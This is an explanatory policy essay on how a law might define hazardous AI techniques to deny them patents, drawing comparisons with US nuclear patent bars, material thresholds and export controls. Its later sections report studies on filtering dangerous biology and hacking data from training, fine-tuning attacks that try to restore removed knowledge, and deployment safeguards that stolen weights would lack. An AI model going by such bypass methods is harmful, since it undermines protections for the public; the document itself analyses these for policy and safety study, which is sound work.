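# Defining hazardous AI techniques for a categorical patent exclusion

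## What a patent exclusion has to decide

A categorical patent exclusion denies patents to a whole class of inventions, however new or inventive they are. The United States has had one for atomic weapons since 1946. US law has no such exclusion for hazardous AI techniques, and one would be harder to write because nuclear technology depends on a few materials that an inspector can measure, while most AI techniques are general-purpose software. Any exclusion must define the inventions it covers in terms that a patent office can apply.

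A patent is a right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, in most countries for twenty years from the date of filing. It does not give the owner permission to use the invention, and refusing a patent does not forbid anyone from using it. In exchange for the right, the inventor publishes a specification, the part of the application that describes the invention and how to make and use it. The claims are numbered sentences that define exactly what the owner may stop others from doing. The specification and the claims can differ greatly in breadth. For example, a specification may have fifty pages on software that finds tumours in X-rays, while claim 1 covers any neural network with a certain kind of layer, whatever the network is for.

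A technically trained examiner reads the application and decides whether the claimed invention is new, useful and not obvious, and whether a skilled reader could make it work from the description. The inventor does not need to have built anything. *Patents on the Fringe*, by the law firm Sunstein, describes two applications from 2002 and 2003 that claimed to generate electricity by running gas through a pipe and heating it to about 500°F quickly enough to set off sustained nuclear reactions. Separate examiners rejected both as inoperative. Examiners can make that judgement from the written application because the physics is settled.

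Wernick (2024), in *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents*, points out that novelty and inventiveness depend on what existed when the applicant filed, which an examiner can look up. To judge harmfulness, the examiner has to foresee how somebody will exploit the invention, perhaps years later and in combination with other technology. No comparable body of knowledge covers those future uses, and many patented inventions never reach the market.

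### The atomic weapons bar

Section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 contains two rules that call for quite different decisions. Under section 151(a), printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, no patent may issue for an invention "useful solely in the utilization of special nuclear material or atomic energy" when used "in an atomic weapon". (Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and any material the regulator adds.) Section 151(b) lets a patent stand, but the patent confers no rights "to the extent that such invention or discovery is used" in atomic weapons. Congress revoked existing patents and rights on the same terms and promised the owners just compensation.

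Suppose a fast electrical switch works equally well in a hospital scanner and in a warhead. Section 151(a) does not bar a patent on it, because the switch has a use outside weapons. Section 151(b) limits the patent, so the owner can sue a rival scanner maker but has no patent rights against whoever puts the switch in a warhead. The patent office does not have to predict how the switch will be used, because that question comes up only in a dispute, when there is an actual use to look at. Examiners do have to apply Section 151(a) correctly at the time of examination, which they can do because one plausible use outside a weapon is enough to defeat the exclusion.

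The examiners' manual, reproduced in BlueIron IP's *Barred by Atomic Energy Act*, allows only a specialist unit, Licensing and Review, to reject applications on this ground. A court can overturn these rejections, as Judge Miller did for a fusion-fuel pellet in *In re Brueckner* (1980).

### Existing laws and bills

As of early December 2026, no US statute bars patents on hazardous AI as a class, and no bill in Congress appears to propose it. The closest bill is the Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act, which three House Republicans introduced in June 2026 and which restricts patents by applicant. According to IPWatchdog's *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act Would Limit Patent Rights of National Security-Designated Entities* (2026), it would stop entities on federal security watchlists from receiving or enforcing US patents. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar aims to stop 'bogus patent lawsuits' being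 filed by America's adversaries* (2026) identifies the watchlists as two registers of companies with ties to the Chinese military and the Federal Communications Commission's list of risky communications equipment. An examiner could apply such a rule by checking the applicant's name without reading the invention, so a listed company would be refused a patent on a training method that an unlisted company could patent.

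Other US bills would regulate AI systems that people build or run. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). MeriTalk reported that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligent systems.

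China has a patent rule written for AI. Article 5 of its Patent Law has long denied patents to inventions that break the law, offend social morality or harm the public interest. Xu (2026) explains in *Analysing China's stricter examination standards for AI-related patent applications* that examiners used to ask mainly whether the product or process was itself a crime or led directly to one, as with machines for counterfeiting money. Since 1 January 2026, the examination guidelines have expressly applied Article 5 to AI applications, including how an invention collects and labels data, sets rules and makes decisions. China IP Law Update's translation, in *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025), includes two examples of refused applications. The first is for a system that recognises mall shoppers' faces to work out which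 mattresses they like. It is refused because Chinese law allows such cameras in public places only for public safety, unless the individual separately consents, and the application does not show that shoppers agreed. The second is for a method of training a self-driving car's emergency model on data that include pedestrians' gender and age, so that the car can choose its path when it cannot avoid a collision, and it is refused because it treats some lives as worth more than others.

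In both cases the offending element appears in the claim itself. The mattress claim recites a face recognition module, and the driving claim lists gender and age among its inputs. Neither example resembles the dangers that worry people about advanced AI, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and it is unclear how an examiner would use the public-interest ground against a method whose text mentions no harm.

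Europe's general bar is narrower still. The European Patent Convention excludes inventions whose commercial exploitation would offend morality or "ordre public" (public order and security). *Exceptions to patentability*, part of the European Patent Office's guidelines for examiners, gives anti-personnel mines as the obvious example and states that objections are likely only in "rare and extreme cases". An invention that could be abused is not excluded for that reason if it also has an acceptable use. Wernick concludes that most patents on AI surveillance therefore escape the exclusion. Almost any dual-use AI technique, meaning one with both harmful and legitimate uses, would escape it for the same reason.

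### Why the question arises

A patent rewards the inventor and publishes instructions for using the invention, and a government may not want to do either for a dangerous method. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats classifying AI research as secret as a serious policy option, because the research behind frontier systems may itself add to the risks. A government considering secrecy for a method would have little reason to reward its inventor for publishing it. The bar on patents for atomic weapons looks like a ready precedent for an exclusion.

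It is less clear that refusing patents would help. An inventor who is refused a patent can still use the method, publish it elsewhere or keep it as a trade secret. Wernick expects that excluding surveillance patents would make developers more secretive and deprive the public of one of its few sources of information about the industry. A patent can also limit who uses a dual-use technology, because the owner can choose the licensees. Wernick reports that the physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the atomic bomb to keep others from using it. Such control lasts only as long as the patent and depends on the owner's good intentions, but an exclusion would remove it.

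An exclusion also conflicts with the principle that patent rights should not depend on the type of technology, which Kappos (2026) defends in *America's Technology-Neutral Patent System Is a Competitive Advantage*. Kappos, a former head of the US patent office, was writing against bills on drug patents, but the principle applies equally to AI. The TRIPS agreement makes it a treaty obligation by requiring members of the World Trade Organization to make patents available in all fields of technology, subject to limited exceptions. These include exceptions for public order and morality and for essential security interests. The text of the security exception, which the Japan Patent Office reproduces, names "fissionable materials" but not AI. A government that excluded AI techniques would therefore have to justify the exclusion as a matter of public order, or fit it under a broader security ground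 such as the one for traffic in arms.

### What a definition has to satisfy

A legislature that still wanted the exclusion would need a legal definition of what it covers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) sets out six requirements for such definitions, drawn from EU and US law. A definition should not be over-inclusive (catching things that need no regulation) or under-inclusive (missing things that do). It should be precise, so that a given case clearly falls inside or outside it. It should be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. It should be practicable, so that whoever applies it can decide with little effort from the information they typically have. And it should be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

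Of these requirements, precision and understandability come from constitutional-level rules. A US court can strike down a statute so vague that people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning. Practicability and flexibility are only good legislative practice, so a law that lacks them is still valid.

Definitions can fail by being too broad or too inflexible. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, describes a New York City task force set up in 2017 to examine the city's use of automated decision systems. A city agency objected that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas, and by the end of its eighteen months the task force had narrowed its aim to working out which systems needed oversight. An influential OECD definition was too inflexible. It covered systems that produce "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", but the programs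 that later appeared for generating pictures and text arguably do none of those, and EU drafters had to add the word "content".

Schuett argues that no definition of "artificial intelligence" can meet the requirements and that lawmakers should define the sources of risk instead. The candidates are a system's technical approach (how it is made), its application (what people use it for) and its capabilities (what it can do). Schuett grades them as follows.

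| Requirement | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Not under-inclusive | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Precise | Met | Met | Met |
| Understandable | Met | Met | Met |
| Practicable | Met | Met | Met |
| Flexible | Unknown | Debatable | Met |

A rule against reinforcement learning (training by reward) would cover programs that play board games, and a rule against systems that can move physical objects would cover vending machines along with industrial robots. Schuett proposes combining elements, for instance "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (supervised learning is learning from labelled examples). Each added element makes the rule less over-inclusive but gives systems another way to fall outside it.

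The row on practicability is the least reliable for a patent office. Schuett had in mind a regulator who can question the developer of an existing system and test how the system behaves. A patent examiner has only the patent filing. The filing should describe the technical approach, because the specification has to explain how to make the invention, and it may describe an application if the applicant chose to mention one. It often will not describe a capability, and the examiner has no system to test. Definitions based on capability also become less precise when the capability is more complex than moving an object. Schuett suggests defining "recursive self-improvement" as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, that covers a chess program that gets better by playing against itself.

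### Four sample claims

Definitions are easier to judge against specific claim language. The four claims below are invented but use the usual form of an opening phrase followed by lettered steps.

> **Claim A.** A method of training a neural network, comprising: (a) estimating, for each example in a training set, how much the network's error would fall from training on that example; (b) discarding examples whose estimate falls below a threshold; and (c) training the network on the remaining examples, whereby the network reaches a given level of performance with less computation than training on the full set requires.

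> **Claim B.** A method of generating candidate molecules, comprising: (a) proposing molecular structures with a generative model; (b) computing, for each structure, a predicted activity against a biological target and a predicted toxicity; (c) scoring each structure so that predicted activity raises the score and predicted toxicity lowers it or, if the operator so selects, raises it; and (d) adjusting the model to propose structures with higher scores.

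> **Claim C.** A system comprising a language model and an isolated copy of a target program, the system configured to: (a) read the program's code; (b) propose inputs expected to make the program violate a security rule; (c) run those inputs on the copy; and (d) report each input that succeeds and the flaw it exploits.

> **Claim D.** A system comprising one or more AI agents with access to a computing cluster, the agents configured to: (a) propose a change to the way a machine-learning model learns; (b) write and run code that trains a model with that change; (c) measure the resulting model's performance; and (d) choose the next change from the results, without human approval between steps.

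Each claim has an ordinary commercial use. Claim A saves money on any training run, and claim D does the routine work of a machine-learning laboratory. A drug company could use claim B to avoid poisonous compounds, and a software firm could run claim C on its own products before release. None of the claims mentions a weapon, a victim or a controlled material. Claim B comes closest to describing a hazard, with the words "or, at the operator's selection, raises". If the applicant deleted those words, the claim would describe ordinary drug-discovery software, and anyone who had built that software could restore the option by changing a plus or minus sign in the score.

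## How nuclear law defines its subject by material

Nuclear law starts with plutonium and highly enriched uranium. An atomic weapon needs kilograms of one or the other, which nobody has by accident, so it is easier to tell apart from civilian technology than a search for poisons is from a search for medicines. In claim B, a single plus or minus sign can separate those two searches. The law then extends to the equipment that produces the materials, the parts of that equipment and information about all of it, and the definitions get harder to apply with each step.

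### Defining and weighing the material

Uranium has several isotopes, which are versions of the element with different masses. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share. Reactors produce plutonium and uranium-233, which hardly exist in nature.

Congress put ordinary uranium and thorium in a class called source material, separate from special nuclear material. Ores also count as source material if they are rich enough, but the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section leaves the percentage to the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The regulations set the minimum at 0.05% by weight of uranium, thorium or the two together, which is 500 grams per tonne of ore. Ordinary granite contains a few grams of uranium per tonne, so without a minimum the definition would cover quarries and building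 sites.

Special nuclear material includes uranium with any enrichment in uranium-235, from slightly enriched reactor fuel to bomb metal. Regulators therefore need a second threshold, which they set at 20% enrichment because the mass of uranium needed for a bomb becomes very large below that level. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* section for special nuclear material defines uranium-235 as "strategic" only if it is in uranium enriched to 20% or more. Uranium-233 and plutonium are strategic at any concentration. The Code's *Exemptions for certain quantities and kinds of special nuclear material* exempts holders of uranium enriched to less than 20% from many of the physical security rules.

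The strictest security applies to anyone who holds a "formula quantity" of strategic material, which means 5,000 grams or more on this count:

> grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 700 grams of plutonium. Its total is 3,000 + 2.5 × 700 = 4,750, just under the 5,000 threshold for Category I, the top security class. Another 100 grams of plutonium would bring the total to 5,000 and put the laboratory in Category I. Plutonium alone reaches the threshold at two kilograms.

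Crossing the 20% enrichment threshold can move a holding of uranium from the lowest category to the highest. Thirty kilograms of uranium enriched to 19% contain 5,700 grams of uranium-235, none of which counts as strategic, so the holding falls in Category III. At 20%, the same amount of uranium contains 6,000 grams, all of which counts as strategic, and the holding falls in Category I. The regulations also contain a smoother measure, the "effective kilogram", which for uranium enriched to 1% or more multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment. By that measure, the holding rises only from 1.08 to 1.20 effective kilograms. The 20% threshold exaggerates a small physical difference, but a plant manager can tell whether a container is above or below it.

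Other duties begin at much smaller amounts. The *Scope* section of the accounting rules in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a licensee to keep records and report on a single gram. The regulations also give two sets of figures for a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction, and both are well below what a bomb needs. One safety rule sets it at 700 grams of uranium-235 or 450 grams of plutonium, and halves both if graphite, heavy water or beryllium may be present. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical mass* section, which helps to divide responsibility between federal and state regulators, uses 350 and 200 grams.

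The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments are not diverting civilian nuclear material, has its own unit, the "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount of material at which the agency cannot rule out somebody making a nuclear explosive from it.

| Material | US formula quantity, if held alone | IAEA significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg | 8 kg |
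| Uranium-233 | 2 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg | 25 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium below 20% | Does not count | 75 kg |

The US figures are lower because they determine how heavily material is guarded against theft, and a thief might take it in several instalments or from several sites. The IAEA is looking for a government that has set aside enough material for one bomb. Both bodies weigh the same isotopes and can check each other's figures. An inspector can measure uranium's enrichment from the gamma rays it gives off or with a mass spectrometer.

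Because the categories rest on physical quantities, a regulator can change the duties attached to them without redefining the categories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would relax many security rules but tighten those for Category II, the middle category. It includes holdings of ten kilograms or more of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. The existing rules for this category date from 1979. Under the proposal, holders would have to detect a theft promptly and be able to delay anyone carrying off material in bulk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) criticizes most of the proposal but supports this part, because it treats reactor fuel enriched to just under 20% as more dangerous than regulators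 had assumed. Experts can therefore disagree about how dangerous a given enrichment is even when they do not dispute the measurement.

### From material to equipment

Under the U.S. Code, a "production facility" is equipment that the NRC has determined by rule to be capable of producing special nuclear material in quantities that matter to national security. The term also covers any important component "especially designed" for such equipment. The federal definition of a uranium enrichment facility similarly covers any equipment "capable of separating the isotopes of uranium", by whatever physical method, except laboratory-scale facilities used only for experiments or analysis. A regulator can therefore classify a machine by what it produces without first determining how it works.

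Exports are harder, because many of the goods used in an enrichment plant look like ordinary industrial supplies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of governments that coordinates nuclear export controls, covers them in two lists.

The first list covers nuclear materials and items "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing them. The phrase comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which members may supply such items to countries without nuclear weapons only if international inspectors can check the material involved. The list includes, for example, the thin-walled tubes that spin inside a gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The word "prepared" also covers adapted equipment, such as a pump relined to withstand uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas used in enrichment. The entries also describe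 materials, shapes and dimensions, so an official can compare an item with the description rather than rely only on what its maker intended.

The second list covers dual-use goods and relies on technical parameters. It includes maraging steel, a very strong alloy, if the steel is capable of an ultimate tensile strength (the greatest pulling stress a material can bear before it breaks) of 1,950 megapascals or more at 20°C. Engineers have used such steel in centrifuge rotors, as well as in aircraft parts, tools and fencing blades. A testing machine can determine whether a sample meets the threshold, whoever the buyer is. The words "capable of" extend the control to steel before the final heat treatment that gives it much of its strength. Otherwise, a seller could ship the steel soft and leave the treatment to the buyer. The entry excludes pieces with no dimension over 75 millimetres.

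This parameter is over-inclusive because it covers steel for fencing blades as well as steel for centrifuges. That is tolerable in export control, where listing an item only means that the exporter needs a licence. An official then looks at who is buying the steel and what for, and can approve a harmless sale. A patent exclusion has no such second stage. If Congress barred patents on all steel above 1,950 megapascals, the maker of a better fencing blade would be refused a patent.

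### The patent bars of 1946 and 1954

The patent bar once covered an earlier step in this chain. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred patents on inventions useful solely "in the production of fissionable material", or solely in using such material or atomic energy "for a military weapon". The 1954 Act removed the bar on production patents and replaced "military weapon" with "atomic weapon".

The change matters most for a machine that can only enrich uranium. In 1946 such a machine was unpatentable even if all its output went to power stations, because enriching uranium counted as producing fissionable material. Since 1954 the bar has not covered it, because fuelling a power station is a use outside weapons. Both versions cover a plutonium core shaped for a bomb. The new wording also removed a doubt about military reactors. A lawyer could have argued in 1946 that a warship is a military weapon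 and that a reactor useful only for driving one was therefore unpatentable. That argument fails under the 1954 law, which defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose "principal purpose" is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device, because a ship's engine has a different principal purpose. The definition also leaves out the missile that carries a warhead, as long as the two can be separated.

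The 1946 rule on production was easier for an examiner to apply because it required knowing only what a machine produced, not what anyone would do with the product. But it worked tolerably only while the government controlled almost all nuclear activity. The 1954 Act opened nuclear power to private companies, and a bar on every enrichment invention would then have denied patents to an industry that Congress wanted to encourage. To avoid that, Congress had to include weapons in the test, which made it depend on "principal purpose", something an examiner cannot measure.

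Congress kept a much wider rule for reporting, which omits the word "solely". Under section 151(c), as codified, anyone who makes an invention "useful in the production or utilization" of special nuclear material or atomic energy must send the government a complete description within 180 days, unless a patent application already describes it. The statute names the Atomic Energy Commission as the recipient, but the Department of Energy now fills that role. The patent office must tell the department about applications that disclose such inventions and give it access to them, and the department must generally keep what it learns confidential. An inventor of civilian reactor parts loses little by filing a report, so a broad definition does less damage in the reporting rule than it would in the exclusion.

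The 1954 exclusion is only partly tied to special nuclear material. It also covers inventions useful solely in using "atomic energy" in a weapon, and the statute defines atomic energy as energy from fission or any other nuclear transformation. That includes fusion, so an invention such as the fuel pellet in *Brueckner* can raise the question of whether the exclusion applies even if it contains no plutonium or enriched uranium.

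### Software, lasers and secret data

Weapons-design software contains no nuclear material. A program might calculate how a plutonium core behaves as explosives crush it, how many neutrons escape and how much energy the core releases. Such work can fall within the statute, because Congress defined "design" to include the information in plans and drawings and the research data behind them, and defined research to include "theoretical analysis". However, much of the underlying mathematics is general. MCNP, a program from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that follows neutrons and other particles through matter, is a standard tool for designing reactors and planning radiation shielding in hospitals. An inventor who found a faster way to do that calculation could claim the method without naming plutonium, and a user could later apply it to a bomb by entering the bomb's dimensions and materials.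 An examiner reading that application would be in much the same position as one reading claim B.

Laser enrichment is a different kind of hard case. Atoms and molecules containing uranium-235 absorb slightly different wavelengths of light from those containing uranium-238, so a finely tuned laser can excite one and not the other, allowing the two to be separated. The best-known version is SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), which the Australian company Silex Systems owns, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*. Global Laser Enrichment, which is commercialising the process in the United States, has moved from bench-scale tests to an industrial-sized separator, the NRC reports. The NRC's *NRC Licenses World’s First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2026) announced a licence for a plant in Kentucky after a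 sixteen-month review.

Under the existing definitions, the Kentucky plant is an enrichment facility because it separates uranium isotopes, however new its method. PolicyRisk's *Laser Nuke Dreams* reports that the company asked for permission to enrich uranium to at most 8%, a level at which even a very large stock stays in Category III. But that limit applies to the product. In principle, further passes through the same kind of separator could take uranium well beyond 8%, and a competent engineer elsewhere would learn as much from the method whatever limit the plant observed.

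Definitions based on nuclear material do not cover knowledge of how to enrich uranium with lasers, because neither a laser nor a document giving the right wavelength is nuclear material. Governments have relied on secrecy instead. The United States and Australia classified the SILEX technology in 2001, although it came from a private company. PolicyRisk notes that parts of the Kentucky application are also classified and can be read only with a security clearance.

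The main legal category for such secrets is Restricted Data. It covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except for data that the government has declassified. Two of the three parts of the definition mention special nuclear material, but whether information is covered depends on its subject, which no instrument can determine. Information can be covered no matter who produced it, even if the government has never seen it. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer said the article drew on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

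Taken literally, the energy branch would cover much of any textbook on power reactors. The category is usable only because officials keep removing information from it, and they must know the field well enough to judge what is safe to release. A definition of hazardous AI by subject would need similar staff, who would probably have more to do because AI methods change quickly and researchers publish thousands of papers a month.

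Congress defined a narrower category, "sensitive nuclear technology", in *22 USC 3203*. It leaves out Restricted Data and covers information that is not publicly available and is important to designing, building or running plants that enrich uranium, reprocess nuclear fuel or make heavy water. The requirement that the information be non-public keeps textbooks out. It would be an awkward test for refusing patents, because an invention might be secret when the applicant files but would normally become public when the patent office publishes the application.

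### What a patent examiner could use

Nuclear materials are scarce and measurable, and for a long time they had few civilian users. All three properties helped make nuclear law workable, but not all of them helped the patent office.

The scarcity of nuclear material mainly helps the people who guard it. They can control weapons by controlling a few stocks and a few kinds of plant, because a bomb-maker cannot easily find a substitute. Scarcity does not help a patent examiner in this way, since refusing a patent does not stop anyone from obtaining plutonium.

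Measurement also helps the patent examiner only indirectly. The patent bar includes none of the weights and percentages above, so an invention for a plutonium bomb is unpatentable whether the bomb uses three kilograms or six. The examiner has no sample to weigh and relies on the specification, where anyone claiming a new bomb core would have to name the metal. The name is useful to the examiner because plutonium means the same thing in every laboratory. Measurements are part of the reason that meaning is settled and two experts will agree on whether a given lump is plutonium.

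A definition also has to suit the people who apply it. Guards at nuclear sites have to keep out contraband, which currently includes "disease causing agents". In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed deleting those words because a site's security programme cannot reasonably be expected to identify such agents. Although the agents are physical, as uranium is, a guard who cannot recognise them cannot apply the rule. Patent examiners would face the same difficulty with an exclusion for AI methods that produce some dangerous behaviour if the behaviour appeared only after months of testing.

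The small number of civilian users was probably the most important condition for the exclusion. A warhead component has almost no other market, so the bar could be absolute with little effect on ordinary industry. The number of civilian users can grow, as the retreat from the 1946 wording showed, and it is growing again for some materials. Many of the small reactors being developed need fuel enriched to just below 20%, and Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that America was rebuilding its fuel industry "at a pace not seen in decades".

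A material definition covers none of the four sample claims. Claim A processes training examples and mentions no substance that a regulator might list. Claim C needs a copy of a target program, which could be almost any software. Claim B comes a little closer because its results are chemical structures. A legislature could list nerve agents by formula, and an examiner could search for them in an application, but claim B covers proposing molecules in general and names none. Claim D includes a physical object, the computing cluster, and computing power is the most obvious candidate for a counterpart to uranium. But laboratories, banks and weather services all run computing clusters, so an examiner learns far less from finding one in a claim than from finding the word "plutonium".

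## Where the hazard in an AI system lies

Nuclear law can start from fissile metal because every atomic weapon needs it. An AI system has no comparable single part. Its developer applies a training technique, which is a procedure for adjusting a model, to data. This produces weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Somebody then deploys the model, deciding who may use it, with what tools and under what safeguards. Finally, the model produces outputs, such as a program or the structure of a molecule.

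A change in any of these parts can make a harmless system dangerous, but a patent claim can describe some of them much more easily than others. Claim A, for example, covers only a training technique. A student who used it to train a network that sorts photographs of flowers would infringe the same patent as a weapons laboratory that used it to train one that designs pathogens.

### Training data

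In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model whose weights anyone can now download. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported that the company had removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. Moonshot then measured how often its models could exploit real software flaws, and *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

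| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyber material | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. It scored almost 48 points higher than K3, while the version trained on everything scored 57 points higher.

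One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes much the same skills as fixing one, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out how it handles odd inputs. The timing of the removal probably mattered too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a huge body of text. K3 had presumably learned something about hacking in that initial training, and leaving material out of post-training would not have erased it.

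In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed dangerous material from the training text before training began. They trained several language models from scratch, each with the same design, 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged each document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the text in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to recheck the flagged documents and restored roughly half of them.

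The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When they scored each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general knowledge.

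O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, whereas earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers argue that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands, so good data may be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used and its test questions had cost more than $200,000 to make.

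These were small models, and the questions only approximate the knowledge that an actual weapon would require. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it usually answered correctly, so a user with the right documents could supply the missing knowledge. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents and does little against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Hacking seems to fall in between, because a model can build much of the skill from ordinary programming.

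The experiment still shows that training data alone can determine whether a model has a particular kind of dangerous knowledge. A patent on the training method would cover both the filtered and unfiltered models. A patent on the filter would look much like claim A, with steps for scoring documents, discarding those on the wrong side of a threshold and training on the rest. Someone could use the same classifier to collect documents on dangerous biology instead of removing them, so an exclusion for methods of selecting such documents could easily cover a safety measure.

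### Weights

Scale can change the result of a training method as much as data can. A small network trained briefly mostly learns common patterns, such as grammar, while a larger one trained for longer on more text can also learn rare facts and carry out tasks with many steps. O'Brien and colleagues used a transformer, the standard design for language models. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

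A patent on the method usually does not specify the size of the network. An applicant has good reason to leave the size open, because a rival could avoid a claim to a network with exactly forty layers by using forty-one. But without the size, an examiner lacks one of the facts needed to judge the danger.

A person who copies a model's weights gets the results of its training without paying for the data or the computation. As Constantin points out, nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from the growing hacking abilities of open models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap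 holds, a dangerous ability that a company keeps behind safeguards may be available for download within a year.

### Whether anyone can patent data or weights

Zuchniarz, in *Rogue AI Patents and the USPTO’s Rejection of Alice*, distinguishes four things that people call an AI invention: a dataset, a training method, a trained model and an application of the model. For a program that recognises dogs, the dataset is a collection of labelled photographs. The method finds the features that dogs share, and the model is the resulting program. An application might be a vet's office using the program to offer dog products to customers at the till. Zuchniarz argues that methods and models should usually be patentable and that datasets and applications should not.

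US law allows patents on processes, machines, manufactures and compositions of matter. A dataset is not a process or a machine, and Zuchniarz thinks it is not plausibly a composition of matter either. That leaves "manufacture", which normally means a physical article. In *Digitech* (2014), the federal court that hears patent appeals refused protection for a set of data describing how a camera or printer renders an image, because information without physical form fits none of the categories.

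Patenting datasets also raises practical problems. Copyright and trade secrecy already protect many datasets, and a patent would require the owner to publish the data. The owner would then struggle to prove that a competitor had trained on it. Zuchniarz also expects many dataset claims to fail as obvious, since a skilled programmer has a clear reason to combine existing data into a useful training set.

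Zuchniarz uses "model" to mean the working program, which is more than its weights. A bare list of weights looks like unpatentable information under the reasoning in *Digitech*. A lawyer could try claiming a computer or storage device that holds the weights, but would still have to define which weights the claim covers. Kimi K3's weights would fill 2.8 billion pages at a thousand numbers per page. A rival could then try to avoid the claim by training the model for one more step, which would slightly change a great many of the weights but leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

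Applicants describe a model by its design, its training or its function. The first two descriptions can fit harmless and dangerous models equally well. A description of the model's function may reveal more, if the applicant chooses to include the dangerous use.

A patent specification need not contain a model's weights or full training data, provided it teaches a skilled reader how to make the invention. Patent law sometimes requires the inventor of a new microorganism to deposit a sample that others can obtain, but it has no such rule for weights. A reader of an AI patent normally gets a procedure and has to find the data and computing power elsewhere. This limits both the danger a published patent adds and the danger a government could prevent by refusing the patent.

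### Deployment

Two products can have the same weights and still present different risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it. Organisations doing defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version calls the pair "two configurations" of one model and says Fable's additional safeguards stop it from performing certain risky tasks.

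In *Same model, different safeguards*, Nachez describes the safeguards in an earlier version as a layer that is separate from the weights and operates while the model runs. A thief who copied only the weights would not get that layer. A patent on the training method would cover Fable and Mythos equally, although Anthropic treats the difference between them as the reason it can offer one to the public and must restrict the other.

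Claim C shows why deployment matters. A software company would use the system to repair its own products, but a criminal could run it on a copy of a bank's software and keep the reports. The claim also doesn't specify a language model, so it covers both a version built on Kimi K3 and a much more capable one built on K3.1 Pro. In a version built on Fable, the model's safeguards might block the search for flaws.

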